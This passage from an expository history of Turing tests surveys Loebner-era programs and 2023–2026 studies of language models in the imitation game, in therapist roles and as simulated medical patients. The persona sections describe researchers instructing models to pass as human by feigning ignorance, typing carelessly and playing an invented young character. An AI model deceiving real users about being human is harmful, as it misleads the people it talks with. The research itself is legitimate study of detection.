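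Loebner gave his serious answer in *why a loebner prize*. He wrote that people had discussed Turing's test for decades but nobody had held one. He thought an annual prize would give programmers time for long-term work, because there would always be another contest. He also thought primitive winners would encourage better entrants, and that research on springs might have turned out useful for something else. Daniel Dennett, who chaired the committee, defended the contest more modestly, telling Shieber that people would learn little about artificial intelligence from it for a long time but might learn something about social psychology.

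Dennett's defence has held up better than Loebner's hope of steady progress. The contests did show how much judges will forgive, and when they stop. But in lecture notes at the University of Rochester, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert compared conversations with the winners of 1997 and 2007 and saw no sign of steady progress. He proposed disqualifying programs that persist in "jocular blather" or "in pursuit of their own topics". The first ban would have disqualified PC Therapist and the second CONVERSE. The second is harder to justify, since many people also pursue their own topics, but it would have forced programmers to work on understanding the judge.

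The computer scientist Hector Levesque objected that a program shouldn't need deception to show intelligence. He and his colleagues proposed short reading questions with two possible answers, which are hard to evade by playing a character. A judge tried one on Rose, the 2014 Loebner winner, typing that a car couldn't fit into a parking space because it was too small and asking what was too small. Rose replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopedia you know."

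## Language models in both roles, 2023–2026

The contest programs used jokes, insults and stock remarks to cover what they couldn't understand. A large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text and composes its own replies, can follow most of what a judge types. Judges are more likely to spot it because it sounds too knowledgeable or too helpful. From 2023 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California, San Diego, ran a series of Turing tests on such models. They included a modern copy of ELIZA with the DOCTOR script in every test and measured how often judges took it for a person.

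### ELIZA gets a score

In the first test, which was open to anyone online, a judge exchanged messages with one respondent for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was human. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, analysed 4,730 of these games. Judges called real people human 66 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent. For GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, the rate ranged from 6 to 50 per cent depending on its instructions, though the 6 per cent comes from only 18 games. The most successful instructions described somebody young and "kind of sassy" who types carelessly, doesn't know much, is bad at maths and isn't afraid to admit it. Whalen had given his simulated cleaner similar weaknesses in 1995.

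In a controlled version that followed, 500 participants each played once. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, actual people 67 per cent and ELIZA, again, 22 per cent.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, went back to Turing's arrangement, in which the judge has to choose between a person and a program, because a judge with only one respondent can call everybody human or everybody a machine. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human respondent, which gave 1,023 usable games of up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing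 test*, added 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants.

The table shows the percentage of games in which the judge picked the program as the human. Random guessing would give 50%. LLaMa is a model from Meta, and a persona prompt is a set of instructions for a model to act as a particular sort of person.

| Program | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
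|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69 | 76 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona prompt | not tested | not tested | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26 | 47 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28 | 42 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without it | 17 | 25 | not tested |

OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the longer test, so that test used GPT-5 instead. All these models are now old, so the figures are more useful for comparing conditions than for judging what current models can do.

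In the fifteen-minute games, judges had time for nearly three times as many messages, but they still couldn't pick out the two language models. One of the main objections to PARRY's results had been that the tests were short, and that objection is weaker here. ELIZA's score fell from 27 to 17 per cent in the longer games, but there were so few of them that the drop could be chance.

### The same model with and without a character

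Nobody ever tested PARRY without its paranoia, or an adult Eugene Goostman, on the same judges as the original. Jones and Bergen made a similar comparison with language models, using prompts with and without a persona. Both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and both supplied recent news and the rules of the game. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

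Across both groups of participants combined, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games with the persona prompt and 36 per cent without it. For LLaMa the figures were 56 and 38 per cent. If the games were independent, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-4.5's gain would run from about 28 to 47 percentage points, a clearer result than any Colby obtained.

It is less clear what the character contributed, because Jones and Bergen's persona prompt added an identity, a way of typing, and an excuse for not knowing things all at once. The reasons judges gave suggest that the typing mattered a good deal. In the five-minute games, about 27 per cent of the reasons concerned language, such as a typo or an informal phrase, and another 23 per cent concerned how the conversation flowed. In the 2023 test, judges often mentioned informal language when they mistook a program for a person, but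 rarely when they correctly recognised a person. They often cited a plausible life story as a reason for judging real people to be human, but seldom for judging programs to be human. This weakens the idea that programs convince by having a past like PARRY's, at least for the models of 2023.

In another comparison, Jones and Bergen changed only how many spelling mistakes a prompt asked for. Asking for some mistakes instead of a few raised one GPT-4 version's score from 35 to 50 per cent. But the lower figure comes from 57 games. The website sent more judges to whichever versions were doing well, so an unlucky start could keep a version's sample small and its score low.

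PARRY's diagnosis excused the program's failure to understand some questions, whereas GPT-4.5 can answer most questions and its persona provides an excuse not to. Judges in the three-party test were most often right when they relied on how a respondent handled questions or on what it didn't know. One explained that the respondent "didn't know something that any AI should know". A language model may have to feign ignorance to seem human, much as Turing's imagined machine had to get a sum wrong.

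Playing a character can also make a respondent less convincing. In the 2024 test, one of the most common reasons judges gave for calling a respondent a machine was that it seemed to be forcing a persona. They also gave this reason when they mistook real people for machines.

GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent raises a further difficulty, because guessing would give 50. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that a machine fails if judges take it for human more often than chance, since its behaviour then differs from the average person's. Colby's group had a similar result when most judges rated the strong version of PARRY as more paranoid than the patient it was paired with. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, so one person might regularly beat another in the same test. They add that the human respondents might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.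 Both points are fair, but they imply that judges were comparing respondents with their own idea of a person, and that the model fitted that idea better than most people did.

### Why some judges chose ELIZA

In the five-minute games, judges chose ELIZA over a real person 31 times out of 133. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 without its persona prompt did better by a statistically significant margin. Some of ELIZA's score may be due to gullible judges, but many of their explanations suggest other reasons. One judge thought the respondent was being sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

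Some judges in 2023 thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. Jones and Bergen suggested two more reasons for its score: it lacks the wordiness and helpfulness people expect from a language model, and it never gives wrong information, since it gives hardly any.

These judges in 2025 took the program's unhelpfulness as a sign of a person who couldn't be bothered. This differs from the ELIZA effect as usually described, in which people believe the program understands them. In 1966 the therapist's role excused unhelpful replies, but the 2025 judges hadn't been told they were talking to a therapist and came up with their own excuse. Their inference depends on having used better chatbots, which nobody had done in the 1960s.

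Other judges identified ELIZA as a program by its odd replies and its failure to follow the conversation. In the three-party test, one judge explained a verdict by saying that a respondent "always asks question back", which is DOCTOR's main technique.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games to test whether other programs could tell which conversation in each pair was between two humans. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, identified ELIZA every time from the transcripts alone, which were also all that Colby's computer scientists had.

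The persona prompt troubled these machine judges almost as much as it had troubled people.

| Judge | Correct when the program had no persona prompt | Correct when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96 per cent | 59 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 93 per cent | 58 per cent |
| People in the original games | 69 per cent | 40 per cent |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks at how statistically predictable a text is, classified 89 per cent of all the pairs correctly, and the persona made little difference to it. Its accuracy was only 59 per cent on ELIZA, whose templates don't resemble a language model's output. So the persona prompt left the statistical traces of machine writing largely in place but changed how the respondent came across to a reader following the conversation.

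### A character written by the model

Jones and Bergen wrote the persona themselves after trying several. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear humanlike but may be worse at working out how to do so. A later experiment in Finland makes this look less certain.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human participants received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The game was in Finnish, and they had predicted that judges would beat chance because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because spoken Finnish differs so much from written Finnish.

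Of 36 Finnish judges, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the program and 3 were undecided. The split is close to that among Colby's psychiatrists, and the sample is just as small. Based on the 33 who decided, the true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 34 to 69 per cent. The Finnish judges had a much better chance of catching the program than the psychiatrists did, though, because they asked their own questions, saw both answers side by side and had no time limit.

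Segersven and Henttonen also worked out which clues had helped. After each question the judge made a provisional choice, and they scored each type of clue as

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

A judge who guessed would score 0 on average. Judges who relied on language scored −0.35, so they would have done better by reversing their answers. They tended to treat colloquial Finnish as proof of a human writer, but the model could write it too. Judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings or tastes, scored 0.14, slightly better than guessing.

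Other evidence on this point conflicts. Questions about human experience were associated with accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, but were among the least useful in the three-party games. None of these experiments assigned questions to judges at random, so the effect of a question can't be separated from the skill of the judge who asked it. The usefulness of such questions may also depend on whether the judge has had the experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

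All of these games were in writing, which hides as much as Colby's teletype did. *Human or Machine?* (2026) used spoken dialogues, and people judged correctly about 73 per cent of the time.

### ChatGPT as the therapist

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, tested a language model in DOCTOR's role. They wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy. In the example they gave ChatGPT, a depressed partner complains of being told to "snap out of it". Thirteen professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, wrote replies knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT. Colleagues chose the best of these for each scene, and the researchers chose the best of ChatGPT's. Then 830 members of the public read one reply to each scene, picked at random from the two, and guessed whether a professional or ChatGPT had written it.

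Readers recognised the therapists' replies 56.1 per cent of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2 per cent. These averages are close to what guessing would produce, but the results varied widely between scenes. In one scene, 78 per cent of readers correctly identified the therapist's reply, while in another only 33 per cent did. With around 400 readers for each reply, chance can't explain such differences. Readers were reacting to something in the text that misled them nearly as often as it helped. Colby's totals may conceal the same pattern.

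Readers also rated each reply on five statements, such as that it was caring and that a good therapist would say it, for a total between 5 and 35. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' averaged 26.1. The supposed author made a bigger difference. Replies that readers attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8.

Hatch and colleagues interpret this as bias against machines, and possibly "technophobia". Their experiment can't establish that, because they randomised who wrote each reply but let readers guess the author. Readers may have attributed a reply to a machine because they found it cold. Telling readers at random that a reply came from a therapist or from ChatGPT would have shown whether they were biased.

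Despite the paper's title, ELIZA took no part in the study. Each scene got a single reply rather than a conversation, and ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long as the therapists'. DOCTOR depended on short prompts and a user who kept talking, so the study tests something closer to an advice column. The paper also mentions an earlier study in which five relationship therapists assessed a session without knowing that an AI had conducted it. They rated it highly, and two of the five guessed that an AI was involved. Like the psychiatrists who first interviewed PARRY, the therapists had no particular reason to suspect a machine.

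### Language models as patients

Colby's idea of a practice patient for medical students has become an active field, but its judges' inexperience is a weakness. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* covers 23 studies, in which 72 per cent of the 398 participants were medical students, who have met far fewer patients than Colby's psychiatrists had. Only 14 of the studies assessed realism.

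Where people do rate realism, the scores are high but not very informative. *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* reports that 81 per cent of ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, but the panel was small and its members agreed too little for the ratings to distinguish between the three models tested.

A stricter method is to set how ill the patient should be and check whether a clinician reaches the same rating. *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, a pilot study, does this for depression. Experienced clinicians scored simulated patients on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, which runs from 0 to 60. Their scores differed from the intended ones by 5.8 points on average, enough to move a patient into a different severity category, and they tended to rate the patients as more ill than intended. The model may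 describe symptoms more vividly than a given score calls for, or it may be unable to convey small differences in severity through speech.

PARRY had a similar fault, since psychiatrists rated it well above real patients for mistrust and suspicion. Exaggerated symptoms help a program pass as a patient because they make the illness easy to recognise, but they are bad training for a student who has to learn what a mild case sounds like.

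Simulated patients can also vary too little. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a language model played a person with a medical problem who asks another model for advice and then decides what sort of care to seek. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and adviser ten times. In 26 of 30 combinations, the simulated patient was right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Real people given the same task varied more and did worse, and the simulated results only weakly predicted theirs.

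Another problem is that simulated patients sometimes include invented details. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, a review of 32 studies, reports rates of between 0.31 and 5 per cent. A student might base a diagnosis on a symptom the model made up. In a Turing test, inventing details is an advantage, because a judge who asks for the name of a respondent's school has no record to check the answer against.

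These studies mostly use what Colby called the dimension-question, rating how realistic the patient seems or how severe the symptoms are. They don't show whether a psychiatrist could tell the simulated patient from real ones, so their results can't be compared with the figures of 56 and 51 per cent for therapists' and ChatGPT's replies.

### What remains of the contrast

The same language model can play therapist or patient, depending on a paragraph of instructions. The roles no longer require different techniques, as they did for ELIZA and PARRY, but they still involve different tasks. A therapist has to respond to another person's troubles, and readers judge the reply by whether it seems caring. The patient needs troubles of his own, in the right proportion and consistent from one answer to the next.

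*The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* points out that ELIZA held no representation of its user. PARRY relied mostly on prewritten sentences, whereas a language model composes each message from its instructions and the conversation so far. If a psychiatrist asked for the bookie's name, PARRY would need a stored answer, but a language model can make up a name and repeat it ten minutes later because it is now part of the conversation.

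This limits how far the findings about PARRY apply to language models. RANDOM-PARRY could pass for a patient because many of PARRY's lines fitted almost any question. A language model composes each reply for a particular question, and such replies usually fit only that question, so a model that gave its replies in random order would probably be much easier to catch.

The modern tests also leave out most of what Wilks and Catizone admired in PARRY. In Jones and Bergen's games, the judge writes first and each side can send only one message at a time. In the Finnish game, the judge asks and the respondents answer. A model can add a remark or question to a reply, but it can't break a silence to start a topic such as PARRY's story about the Mafia. The gain from the persona prompt is therefore good evidence that having a specific character helps, but much weaker evidence that having a story ready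 to tell does.
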